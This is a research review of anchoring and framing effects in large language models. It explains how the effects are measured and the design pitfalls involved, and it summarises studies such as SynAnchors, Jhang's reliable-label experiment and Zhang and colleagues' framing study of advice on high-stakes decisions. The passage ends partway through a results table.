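# Anchoring and framing effects in the outputs of large language models

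## What are anchoring and framing effects, and how are they measured in a language model?

An anchoring effect is a shift in a numerical estimate towards a number that came before it. A framing effect is a change in an answer when the same facts are worded differently. Psychologists first described both in people, and researchers now run similar experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These effects matter in practice because people use the models to estimate quantities, compare options and grade texts, and the prompt (the text a model receives) often contains numbers and wordings that somebody chose for other reasons.

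### Two demonstrations with people

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among participants who got a 10 and 45 per cent among those who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap. The wheel had no connection with the United Nations, so participants had no reason to change their estimates based on the number.

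The standard example of framing is the 600-lives problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). In the problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of 152 people chose between Program A, which saves 200 people, and Program B, which has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another 155 people read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people die, and under Program D there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 people die. Only 22 per cent of this group chose C.

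Since 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead, A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. All four leave 200 survivors on average. A cautious person can reasonably take the sure option and a bolder one the gamble, but no fixed attitude to risk favours the sure option in one wording and the gamble in the other. (The argument does need readers to take "200 people will be saved" as exactly 200, with the other 400 dead, which the first version leaves unsaid.)

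Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters slightly less to them than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, while losing 400 for certain seems worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600. The wording sets the reference point, so changing the wording reverses the preference.

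### How well the human findings on anchoring have held up

Classic anchoring, in which people answer a comparison question and then give an estimate, is one of the best-supported findings in psychology. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) rank it among the most important truths about human judgement. The Many Labs project, an international replication effort, asked about 5,000 people four estimation questions in 2014 and found the effect again.

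Results are less consistent outside that form. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that incidental numbers in the surroundings, which participants are not asked to consider, also influence judgements. A much larger replication of one of their studies found no effect. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had 55 business students compare the prices of goods with the last two digits of their own social security numbers, and students with higher digits offered more. A similar Swedish experiment also found this effect. Two other experiments, in which the organisers rolled dice in front of the participants, did not. But they also asked for selling prices instead of buying prices, so the dice may not explain the difference.

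Psychologists also disagree about what causes anchoring. According to the oldest account, people start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. If so, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 people and found no such effect of time. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two alternatives, the anchoring effect disappeared. They would discard the current version of the model, though they still expect some adjustment model to succeed. According to the main rival account, selective accessibility, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. One of the key results supporting this account has failed to replicate. Simmons and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. Both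 are at most candidate explanations for anchoring in a language model.

A claim that a model anchors "like a human" therefore has a firm reference point only for the explicit two-question task.

### What a language model returns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Asking a model the same question ten times in the same words can therefore produce several different numbers, so "the model's estimate" is shorthand for a distribution of answers.

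An experimenter can sample that distribution by asking the question many times, or read it from the model's probabilities if the provider exposes them. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) asked language models the African-countries question with the original anchors, 10 and 65, and compared the distribution of answers under each. He counted a shift as anchoring if the expected answer, computed from the model's probabilities, was higher under the high anchor.

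Models are easier to test than people in one respect. A model without stored memory starts each call with only the prompt, so a researcher can test every condition on the same model. Experiments on people usually compare separate groups, because a person who has answered a question after seeing the number 10 cannot forget that before answering again with 65.

### Measures of the shift

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, gave anchoring research its usual yardstick. A calibration group first estimates each quantity with no anchor. The experimenters then set a low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and a high one at the 85th, and new participants answer the comparison question before they estimate. The anchoring index is

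index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel figures, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36, so the estimates moved a little over a third as far as the anchors did. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did, and a negative value means the estimates moved away from the anchor.

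Many quantities, such as populations or distances, have no upper limit, and errors about them tend to be proportional. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, therefore uses logarithms:

log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Jhang sets the anchors at the true value times 1.5 and divided by 1.5. If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200, which differ from it by the same ratio but not by the same amount. Suppose a model answers 330 after the high anchor and 280 after the low one. The log index is ln(330/280) ÷ ln(450/200) = 0.164 ÷ 0.811, or about 0.20.

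The ordinary index for these figures is also 0.20, because the anchors are close together. With anchors of 100 and 10,000 and estimates of 300 and 3,000, the ordinary index is 0.27 and the log index is 0.50. Two studies with identical answers can therefore report quite different index values, so anyone comparing them has to check which formula each study used.

For choices the simplest measure is a difference in shares. In the 600-lives problem 72 per cent took the sure option in the gain wording and 22 per cent in the loss wording, a framing effect of 0.50. Many tests of language models instead offer a row of numbered options, say from "reduce the budget sharply" to "increase it sharply", and compare a control version of a scenario with a treatment version that adds the anchor or changes the frame. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores such items as

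bias score = (treatment mean − control mean) ÷ (number of options − 1)

with the sign arranged so that a positive score means movement in the direction found in people. If the average choice on an 11-option scale goes from option 5.0 to option 6.5, the score is 1.5 ÷ 10 = 0.15. The sign matters, because a model can depart from consistency by moving the opposite way from people. Some analyses drop the sign and report only the size of the score. That has a cost, since random variation between runs then always adds to the average and never cancels.

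Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. The shift of 1.5 options gives a d of 0.75 if the answers have a standard deviation of 2, and a d of 3 if the standard deviation is 0.5. In human studies, answers vary mostly because people differ, but one model's answers may vary only because of repeated sampling, and a lower temperature usually reduces that variation. A model can therefore have a very large d even when its answers shift only slightly, and its d is not directly comparable with one from a human study. Comparing d between human studies can also mislead. Many Labs reported a larger standardised anchoring effect than Jacowitz and Kahneman had, although the shifts in raw units were smaller on every question.

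### When a shift is an error

A model that shifts its estimate towards a number in its prompt may be right to do so. If a user writes that a surveyor measured a bridge at 450 metres, a good estimate of the bridge's length should take that into account. A number that the prompt presents as evidence, like this one, is an informative anchor. An irrelevant anchor, such as the output of a random-number generator, carries no information about the answer.

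How far an anchor should pull an estimate depends on how uncertain the judge is and how reliable the anchor is. Let V be the variance of the judge's own uncertainty about a quantity, and let A be the variance of the error in the anchor, treated as a noisy reading of the true value. If the errors are bell-shaped, the best estimate puts a weight of V ÷ (V + A) on the anchor and the rest on the judge's own estimate. This weight is the anchoring index, because moving the anchor by 100 units moves the estimate by 100 times the weight. For a random number, A is in effect infinite, so the right index is 0. It is also 0 for a judge who already has the answer, because V is 0, however good the source of the anchor. The right index approaches 1 when the judge knows nothing and the source is good. It is 0.5 when judge and source are equally uncertain, though the same index could be a serious bias in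 an experiment with random anchors.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports results at both ends of that range for a single model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B. The median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, which no training text could have covered. The human baseline that Bose uses is about 0.49. For the invented commodities, the anchor was the only figure the model had to go on, and Bose gives equal weight to the readings that using it was biased and that it was rational. The test could not show how the model behaves with partial knowledge, where people's estimates typically move about halfway toward the anchor.

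A model's partial knowledge is hard to measure, and the accuracy of its answers is a poor proxy for its confidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites behavioural work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident but wrong, while low-confidence models remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate.

Jhang's design separates the two kinds of anchor by keeping the numbers fixed. The prompt attributes the figure either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". The difference between the indices for the two conditions shows how far the model responds to the stated source. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the "reliable" figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5 and a model that relies on it ends up further from the truth. A low index is ambiguous because a model that knows the answer may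 ignore the figure in both conditions. Jhang therefore screened for known answers before the main experiment, which left three of the six model configurations without confirmatory anchoring tests.

Testing for error is simpler with framing than with anchoring. If two descriptions of a choice are equivalent, a systematic difference between the model's answers to them is an inconsistency. Researchers can identify it without knowing which answer is better, but they need to check that the descriptions are equivalent.

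### What a sound design needs

A model that answers 330 after an anchor of 450, when the correct answer is 300, might have answered 330 without the anchor. Testing this requires a control condition that asks the same question with no anchor. The control also shows whether the model could answer correctly in the first place.

Experiments need both a high and a low anchor because the two may shift estimates by different amounts. When Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people the length of the Mississippi, the median answer was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one, a shift of 500 miles down and 700 up. A high anchor alone also couldn't show whether any extra number in the prompt would raise estimates. In human studies, researchers use the control group's estimates to choose the anchors. *Anchoring effect*, a book chapter on the standard experiment, describes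 setting them one standard deviation above and below the mean of those estimates.

Running each version of an item repeatedly reduces the noise from random sampling. Suppose a model's choices on an 11-option scale have a standard deviation of 2 options, and a study runs each version ten times. The standard error of the difference between the two means is then about 0.9 options, or 0.09 on the bias score, which is more than half the example effect of 0.15. Even if there were no effect, the score's average absolute value would be about 0.07.

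More runs make the result for one item more precise, but they don't show whether other items would behave the same way. Statistics that count every run as a separate observation therefore overstate the evidence, sometimes grossly. Kraishan, for example, had 85 scores for loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but they came from only five scenarios, each put to models at 17 settings. The mean score was −0.586, with a d of −0.88. Treating the 85 scores as independent would give a t statistic (the mean divided by its standard error) of about −8, which chance would almost never produce. Kraishan instead tested the five scenario means, which gives t = −1.91 with four degrees of freedom and a corrected p-value of .256. The size of the shift varied between scenarios, and scoring each one 17 times could not make up for having only five. Jhang handles the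 same problem by bootstrapping whole items, which means redrawing the set of questions thousands of times, keeping all the answers to a question together, and measuring how much the result varies. Bose released 41,904 trials and warns that they are not independent samples, but has yet to run an analysis that allows for the clustering.

Two measurement problems are specific to language models. First, the software that extracts answers can record a repeated anchor as the model's estimate, which creates a false anchoring effect. For this reason, Kraishan's extraction program accepted only numbers within the range of the options. Second, the training data very probably included descriptions of the wheel of fortune and 600 lives experiments and their results, so models might reproduce the published pattern. Bose therefore ran each experiment in its textbook form and again with invented content,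 and also varied whether a line in the prompt named the effect being studied. Naming the effect hardly changed anchoring.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much an anchoring result can depend on design choices, even in a careful experiment. Vaccaro combined nine models with three system prompts (standing instructions that precede the question), three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This produced 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment, each of which a researcher could defend. The anchoring indices ranged from below 0 to above 1, compared with a typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6. Each version uses a single question, so some of that range must come from differences between questions, and results averaged over many questions would vary less. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration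 and takes no position on whether models anchor. She worries about selective reporting, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try prompts until one shows the effect. She proposes that researchers register the exact model version, full prompt, temperature and exclusion rules before collecting data, along with the number of prompts they tried in pilot runs.

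## How far does a number in the prompt pull a model's estimate?

### The first experiments

Jones and Steinhardt made an early attempt to apply Tversky and Kahneman's methods to language models in 2022. They rewrote existing prompts to provoke errors and measured how far the model's accuracy on the task fell, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025). A fall in accuracy shows that the added material does damage, but not that the answers moved towards it, because text that merely confused the model would also lower accuracy.

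Lou and Sun put questions to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and varied a hint in the prompt that gave either a fact or an expert's opinion. Only 11 of the 162 differences they calculated ran against the direction of the hints. If the hints had no influence, the differences would go each way about equally often, so the result leaves little doubt that the hints pulled the answers. But this count gives a shift of 1 per cent the same weight as a shift of 50 per cent. An expert's opinion is also informative, so a model that takes some account of it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The effect appeared in the stronger GPT models too, and telling the models to ignore the hint did not remove it.

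### SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues wanted a test that was closer to the original psychology experiments and measured the size of the shift. They built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions first released in May 2025 and revised in March 2026. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated candidate questions from a few human examples. People then filtered the candidates and looked up the true values.

Sixty of the questions use the two-question procedure, which Huang and colleagues call semantic priming. For example, they show the model the question "How many fjords are there in Norway?" and ask whether the number is higher or lower than 2500. The model must reply with only "Higher" or "Lower". In the next message, they ask for the number itself, with the first exchange still in the conversation. Each question has a high and a low anchor, and they ran each version 100 times.

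The other forty questions test numerical priming, in which the anchor has nothing to do with the question and the model doesn't have to compare anything. For example, the prompt states that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. The experimenters collected 100 answers with the anchor and 100 without it.

For the comparison questions, Huang and colleagues calculated Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index from the medians and dropped its sign. A question counted as anchored if the index exceeded 0.4 and a t-test gave p < 0.05. They chose 0.4 because human studies usually find an index between 0.4 and 0.6. For the stray-number questions they used

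relative error = average of |answer with the number − answer without it| ÷ answer without it

and counted a question as anchored if this exceeded 0.2, again with p < 0.05. They discarded the highest and lowest 15 per cent of answers, and left out any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Anchored, comparison questions | Anchored, stray-number questions | Anchored, all questions | Questions counted (worked out from the percentages) |
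|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% | 84 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% | 92 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% | 100 |
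| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% | 99 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 100 |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as anchoring on 22 to 61 per cent of questions. The upper figure comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that often failed to give a usable answer. The three percentages reported for it are consistent only if 38 questions counted, of which two were comparison questions, so its 60.5 per cent almost entirely reflects the effect of stray numbers. Among the models with at least 90 usable questions, the range is 22 to 51 per cent.

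The larger models and the reasoning models anchored less often, but models of about the same size also differed. Mistral-7B anchored on 63 per cent of the comparison questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 38 per cent.

Stronger models also improved much more on the stray-number questions than on the comparison questions. Qwen3-235B anchored on only 2 of the 40 stray-number questions, compared with 27 of 40 for Llama-3.2-1B, but it still anchored on 20 of the 60 comparison questions. Because of cost, it had only 30 answers per version, which makes a significant result slightly harder to reach. One plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of question is that a comparison question looks like a hint. Somebody who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2500 fjords has usually picked a number in the right region, and the prompt contains no sign that the number is arbitrary. Tversky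 and Kahneman's participants, by contrast, watched their number come from the spin of a wheel. Some of the movement that SynAnchors records may therefore be a reasonable inference about the questioner.

The choice of questions adds to this. Jhang reviewed the 60 comparison questions for reuse and found that 19 had no factual answer, because they asked about things like preferences, bargaining or compensation. Another five had ambiguous units or quantities, or doubtful true values. A model asked how much compensation would be fair has little to go on except the figure in the prompt.

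### What the SynAnchors thresholds count

The percentage of questions counted as anchored depends on the threshold. A model with an index of 0.35 on every question would score 0 per cent, although its estimates would move about a third as far as the anchors do. Qwen3-235B's score of 22 per cent therefore does not rule out influence on the other 78 per cent of its answers. Dropping the sign of the index also means that a question can count as anchored even if the model moved away from the anchors.

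The measure for stray numbers is weaker because it compares individual answers, which vary even when the prompt stays the same. If a model's estimates of the pelican's weight have a standard deviation of 18 per cent of their average, two answers drawn at random differ by about 20 per cent on average. The question therefore reaches the 0.2 threshold even if the slot machine has no effect. With 100 pairs, a shift of about 5 per cent in the average, in either direction, is then enough to give p < 0.05 and count the question as anchored. Trimming the extreme answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Small models' answers probably vary more, so these models are likely to look worse on this measure than they should.

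Another broad study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring. With the control prompt, the model estimates a quantity. The treatment prompt adds an instruction to compare the quantity with a given number first. In both cases the model answers on an 11-point percentage scale instead of giving a free numerical answer, and any difference between the two estimates counts as the anchoring effect.

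The fixed scale makes answers easy to extract and rules out absurd ones, but it is coarse. If the steps are ten percentage points apart, a pull of three points doesn't change the answer when the model's estimate is in the middle of a step, but changes it by ten points when it pushes the estimate across a boundary. Averaging over many items evens this out, but the result for a single item is a poor measure of the pull's strength.

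### The same number with two labels

Jhang's experiment, from November 2026, addresses the question that SynAnchors leaves open, which is how much of the movement comes from treating the anchor as information. The 50 main questions consist of 30 from SynAnchors, all with a factual answer, and 20 new ones. Each anchor is a factor of 1.5 above or below the truth and carries either the random-generator label or the reliable-source one. (Jhang mentions a higher-or-lower question only for the random version, so the two may differ in more than the label.)

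Jhang tested models much newer than most of those in the SynAnchors table. They were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, the latter with its reasoning mode switched off. The table gives the log index for ordinary single answers, with 95 per cent intervals. The column of known answers comes from a preliminary round with ten other questions and no anchors.

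| Model | Known answers in the preliminary round | Index, random generator | Index, reliable reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
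| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

In the four commercial configurations, a number labeled as random had almost no effect on the average estimate. The intervals are consistent with a small pull, at most about 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 0.2 for Gemini Flash at low effort, but not with one near the human range of 0.4 to 0.6 on these questions.

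The figures for the two open models support much weaker conclusions. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 suggests that its estimates change almost in proportion to the random anchor, but the interval includes zero. Random variation has a large effect on the index because Jhang made one call per version in the main run and the anchors are close together. If two answers to the same question differ by a factor of ten, the index for that question is ln(10) ÷ ln(2.25), or about 2.8, whatever the cause. The width of the interval for Qwen3-8B implies that its indices had a standard deviation of about 4.4 across questions. An index of 4.4 means that the estimate after the high anchor was about 35 times the estimate after the low one, and anchors that differ by a factor of 2.25 can't plausibly cause a gap that large. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

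Qwen3-8B's estimates were extremely unstable, and a few questions may have strongly influenced its average index. That would explain the negative index for the reliable reference better than any account in which the model relies on a random generator and discounts a reference work. The near-zero index for gpt-oss-120b is just as uncertain, since it is compatible with both no pull and an almost complete one.

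### Why known answers removed most of the tests

Before the main run, Jhang planned four anchoring tests for each of the six configurations. One tested whether a random number shifts the model's estimate when it gives a single answer, and another tested whether the same number shifts it more when labeled reliable. The other two used a format in which the model gives five weighted estimates. Only three of the 24 tests remained in the final plan.

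Jhang dropped all the anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings because at least 80 per cent of their preliminary estimates counted as known answers. A model that knows the answer may ignore the anchor whether or not it is prone to anchoring, so Jhang kept these results only as description. Simulations then showed that 50 questions were too few to settle several of the other tests. Jhang had also decided to use Qwen3-8B only for description.

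Two of the three surviving tests checked whether the random number raised or lowered estimates, one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one for gpt-oss-120b. Neither found a significant effect (p = .32 and p = .44). This result is informative for Claude because the interval is narrow, but it is not informative for gpt-oss-120b.

The preliminary round also shows that a set of questions can quickly become outdated. Huang and colleagues checked that their models did not already know the SynAnchors answers. Six of Jhang's ten preliminary questions came from that set, and each question received two unanchored estimates. GPT-6.1 Sol's 80 per cent means that 16 of its 20 estimates were correct enough to count as known. At most eight of those were for the four new questions, so at least eight of its twelve estimates on SynAnchors questions counted as known. Part of the apparent progress since 2025 may therefore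 come from models knowing more of the answers.

However, the reliable label could still sway models that knew the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol had an index of 0.43. If it had known the answers to 80 per cent of the main questions and kept them all, for an index of 0 on those questions, the remaining 20 per cent would need an average index above 2. It is far more likely that the model abandoned or adjusted answers it would have got right by itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much the same, but Gemini at high effort did not.

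Following a reference labelled reliable is not clearly an error, because nothing in the prompt showed that the reference was wrong. The practical risk is that anyone who can insert a false figure with a respectable label into the prompt can move these models' estimates roughly halfway towards it on a log scale.

### Prices and negotiations

In a negotiation, the anchor is usually the opening offer. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated price negotiations between language models and instructed the seller to exploit the anchoring effect. Using an objective and a subjective measure, they concluded that the effect influences the models as it does people, though reasoning models were less susceptible.

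Unlike a number from a slot machine, an opening offer is chosen by the seller and may reveal something about the item or how little the seller would accept. A buyer who knows nothing else should give it some weight, so a shift in the final price could reflect either sensible reasoning or bias. Separating the two would require a condition in which the buyer knows that the opening price was drawn at random. The distinction may matter less than the cost to someone who is using a model to buy on their behalf. With an index of 0.3, each extra $100 in the seller's opening price would add $30 to what the buyer considers reasonable.

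*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* describes a simpler experiment on the price of a smartwatch. Five models each answered 20 times under each of two anchoring conditions. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13.12 per cent, or about 0.13 on the scale used for the other studies, and GPT-4.5 had 5.67 per cent. The other three models gave the same price in every run under both conditions.

That result is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because twenty identical answers from a model are no more informative than one, and they all concern a single product. A t-test cannot be calculated when neither group varies and the means are equal. The models may have had a firm estimate of the price of such a watch, or they may have defaulted to a conventional price that a moderate anchor could not shift. The same models might behave differently with a less familiar product. The experiment does show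 that anchoring is not universal, since the same task shifted two models' estimates and left three unchanged.

### Why the results differ

GPT-4o appears in several of these studies, and its results vary between them. Its average index was 0.34 on the SynAnchors comparison questions and 0.13 for the smartwatch. A stray number affected it on 13 per cent of questions and a comparison number on 37 per cent. The SynAnchors table shows real differences between models, but a single figure for how much GPT-4o anchors would be misleading.

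Some of the variation comes from how each study counts anchoring. Suppose a model consistently answers 330 after an anchor of 450 and 280 after an anchor of 200, which gives an index of 0.20. This is a clear case of anchoring in Lou and Sun's count, which uses only the direction of the shift. It would not count under the SynAnchors rule, which has a threshold of 0.4. It is also twice the 0.10 that Jhang set as the smallest effect worth attention, yet the shift might not show up on an 11-point scale. Any percentage of "anchored" answers therefore needs to be reported with the threshold used.

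The index also depends on how far apart the anchors are. If the same model also answered 330 and 280 after anchors of 4,500 and 20, the index would fall from 0.20 to about 0.01, although the gap between its answers would be the same. A judge who treats the anchor as evidence should also give less weight to a figure that can't be right. Jhang's anchors always stand in the same ratio to the truth, so the questions are comparable, but the experiment covers only moderate anchors. A model that ignores a figure 50 per cent too high might still react to one that is ten times too high, or the reverse. *AnchorBench*, a benchmark that Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues presented in 2026, is designed for this problem. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varies how the number enters the prompt.

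The label that tells a model where a number came from can matter as much as the choice of model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, changing the label from a random generator to a reliable reference raised the index by 0.47. In SynAnchors, which tested eleven models from very small to very large, the gap between the highest and lowest average index was 0.34. The two studies calculate the index differently, so the comparison is rough. SynAnchors doesn't label its comparison numbers, so its indices may depend on whether each model treats them as informative. This alone could account for much of the difference between the indices of around 0.3 for the best models in 2025 and those near zero in Jhang's random condition, even if the models had not changed.

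Question difficulty is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. Stronger models can answer more questions correctly, so they would show lower indices on a fixed set of questions even if their response to uncertainty had stayed the same. Confidence is a further complication. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that a model's wrong numerical estimates can be as resistant to anchors as its right ones. The contrast Bose found between general knowledge and invented commodities is still the clearest sign of how much difficulty matters. The newest commercial models' low indices have so far come from questions they could mostly answer correctly, while people often ask a model for an estimate because nobody has the answer yet.

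## Do equivalent wordings lead to different answers?

Researchers have reworded prompts for language models in several ways, and whether the answer changes depends a good deal on which way they chose.

### Ways of wording a choice

The 600-lives problem is an example of risky-choice framing, which presents the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as either gains or losses. Attribute framing describes one thing in positive or negative terms. For example, people usually judge an operation more favourably when a surgeon says it succeeds in 90 per cent of cases than when the surgeon says it fails in 10 per cent. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth distinguished these two forms in a 1998 typology. Negative wording can have opposite effects in the two forms, making people more willing to gamble in the 600-lives problem but less willing to have the operation.

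A yes-no rewording changes the question but not the description of the situation. For example, someone who has discovered a colleague's fraud can ask "Should I report her?" or "Should I keep this to myself?" Answering "yes" to the first question is the same decision as answering "no" to the second.

### When two wordings are equivalent

Two statements are equivalent if a reader can work out each from the other without further assumptions. A 60 per cent chance that a treatment works is equivalent to a 40 per cent chance that it doesn't, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. A 40 per cent chance that the treatment makes the patient worse is a different claim, since the treatment might also change nothing. Similarly, in the yes-no pair, a model can answer "no" both to reporting the colleague and to keeping quiet without contradicting itself, unless the prompt rules out other options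 such as speaking to her in private.

Even two exactly equivalent wordings can suggest different things about the speaker. Suppose half of the people who ask for advice are worried about their plan and half are keen on it, and that worried people mention the chance of failure 70 per cent of the time and keen people 30 per cent. If someone uses the failure wording, the probability that they are worried rises from 0.50 to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.70. The plan's chance of success is the same, but good advice also depends on how much risk the person wants to take, so a slightly more cautious answer could be reasonable.

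Defaults can carry even more information. A pre-ticked box on a form often implies a recommendation, because it reflects somebody's view of what suits most people. Jhang notes that earlier prompts on this subject often combined such a recommendation with the label "current option" or with a prefilled choice, so any of these could have caused a shift in the answers.

### Success and failure in high-stakes advice

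Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether a model's advice on serious personal decisions depends on how the user states the odds. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the researchers kept and edited 240, with 60 in each of four areas: health care, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Every scenario appears with a 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent chance of a good outcome. Each of these has three versions, one stating the chance of success, one stating the chance of failure and one labelled "neutral". The neutral version still refers to the probability of a positive outcome, so Zhang and colleagues give it a secondary role. There are 2,880 prompts in total.

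Seven models answered each prompt once at temperature 0. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and to score the risk of the action and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

In one finance scenario, a person is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. At the 60 per cent level, the success version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", while the failure version gives a 40 per cent chance that it will not. Both are followed by the question "What should I do?"

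If a good outcome doubles the $8,000 and any other outcome loses all of it, the expected gain is 0.6 × $8,000 − 0.4 × $8,000 = $1,600 in both versions. Worse terms could make the figure negative, but it would be negative in both. The prompt doesn't give the terms, so "uncertain" is a defensible answer, and so is "no" for somebody who can't afford to lose the money. But the odds are the same in both versions, so they give no reason to answer "uncertain" to one and "no" to the other.

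Across the seven models, the recommendation differed between the success and failure wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 complete comparisons, or 32.4 per cent (95 per cent interval 30.5 to 34.4). Only 42 of these were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 cases the model answered "uncertain" to the success wording and "no" to the failure wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". In the remaining 129 cases, the failure wording produced the more favourable answer. Random variation alone would not produce a split of 1,982 to 129, which is strong evidence that the failure wording systematically made the models more cautious.

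Zhang and colleagues also measured the random variation directly. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran every version three times on three of the models. Two answers to an identical prompt differed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons, whereas answers to the success and failure wordings differed in 34.3 per cent, a gap of 27 points. In the main run, subtracting the 129 changes from the 1,982 leaves 28 per cent of all comparisons. The two estimates cover different sets of models and scenarios, but in both, the wording itself changes a little over a quarter of recommendations.

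A move from "uncertain" to "no" is milder than a reversal, though it could still put a patient off a treatment. Three annotators rated 140 pairs of responses on a five-point scale without knowing which wording had produced them. They rated the responses to the failure wording as making the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and giving more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23), though they agreed with one another only moderately. The figure of 32 per cent depends on the answer format. If "yes" and "no" had been the only options, a model near the boundary would have had to choose one, and the experiment doesn't show how often the wording would have determined that choice.

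GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, changed its recommendation in 63 per cent of comparisons. The other six ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33 per cent for GPT-5, averaging about 27 per cent. The order of the models is not very stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main run (33 against 23 per cent) but a much lower one with the conversational prompts (14 against 32 per cent). Zhang and colleagues pool the four domains, so it is unclear whether medical advice is more sensitive to wording than financial advice.

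They do break down the risk and confidence scores by the chance of success:

| Chance of success | Number in the success wording | Number in the failure wording | Risk score, failure minus success wording | Confidence score, failure minus success wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
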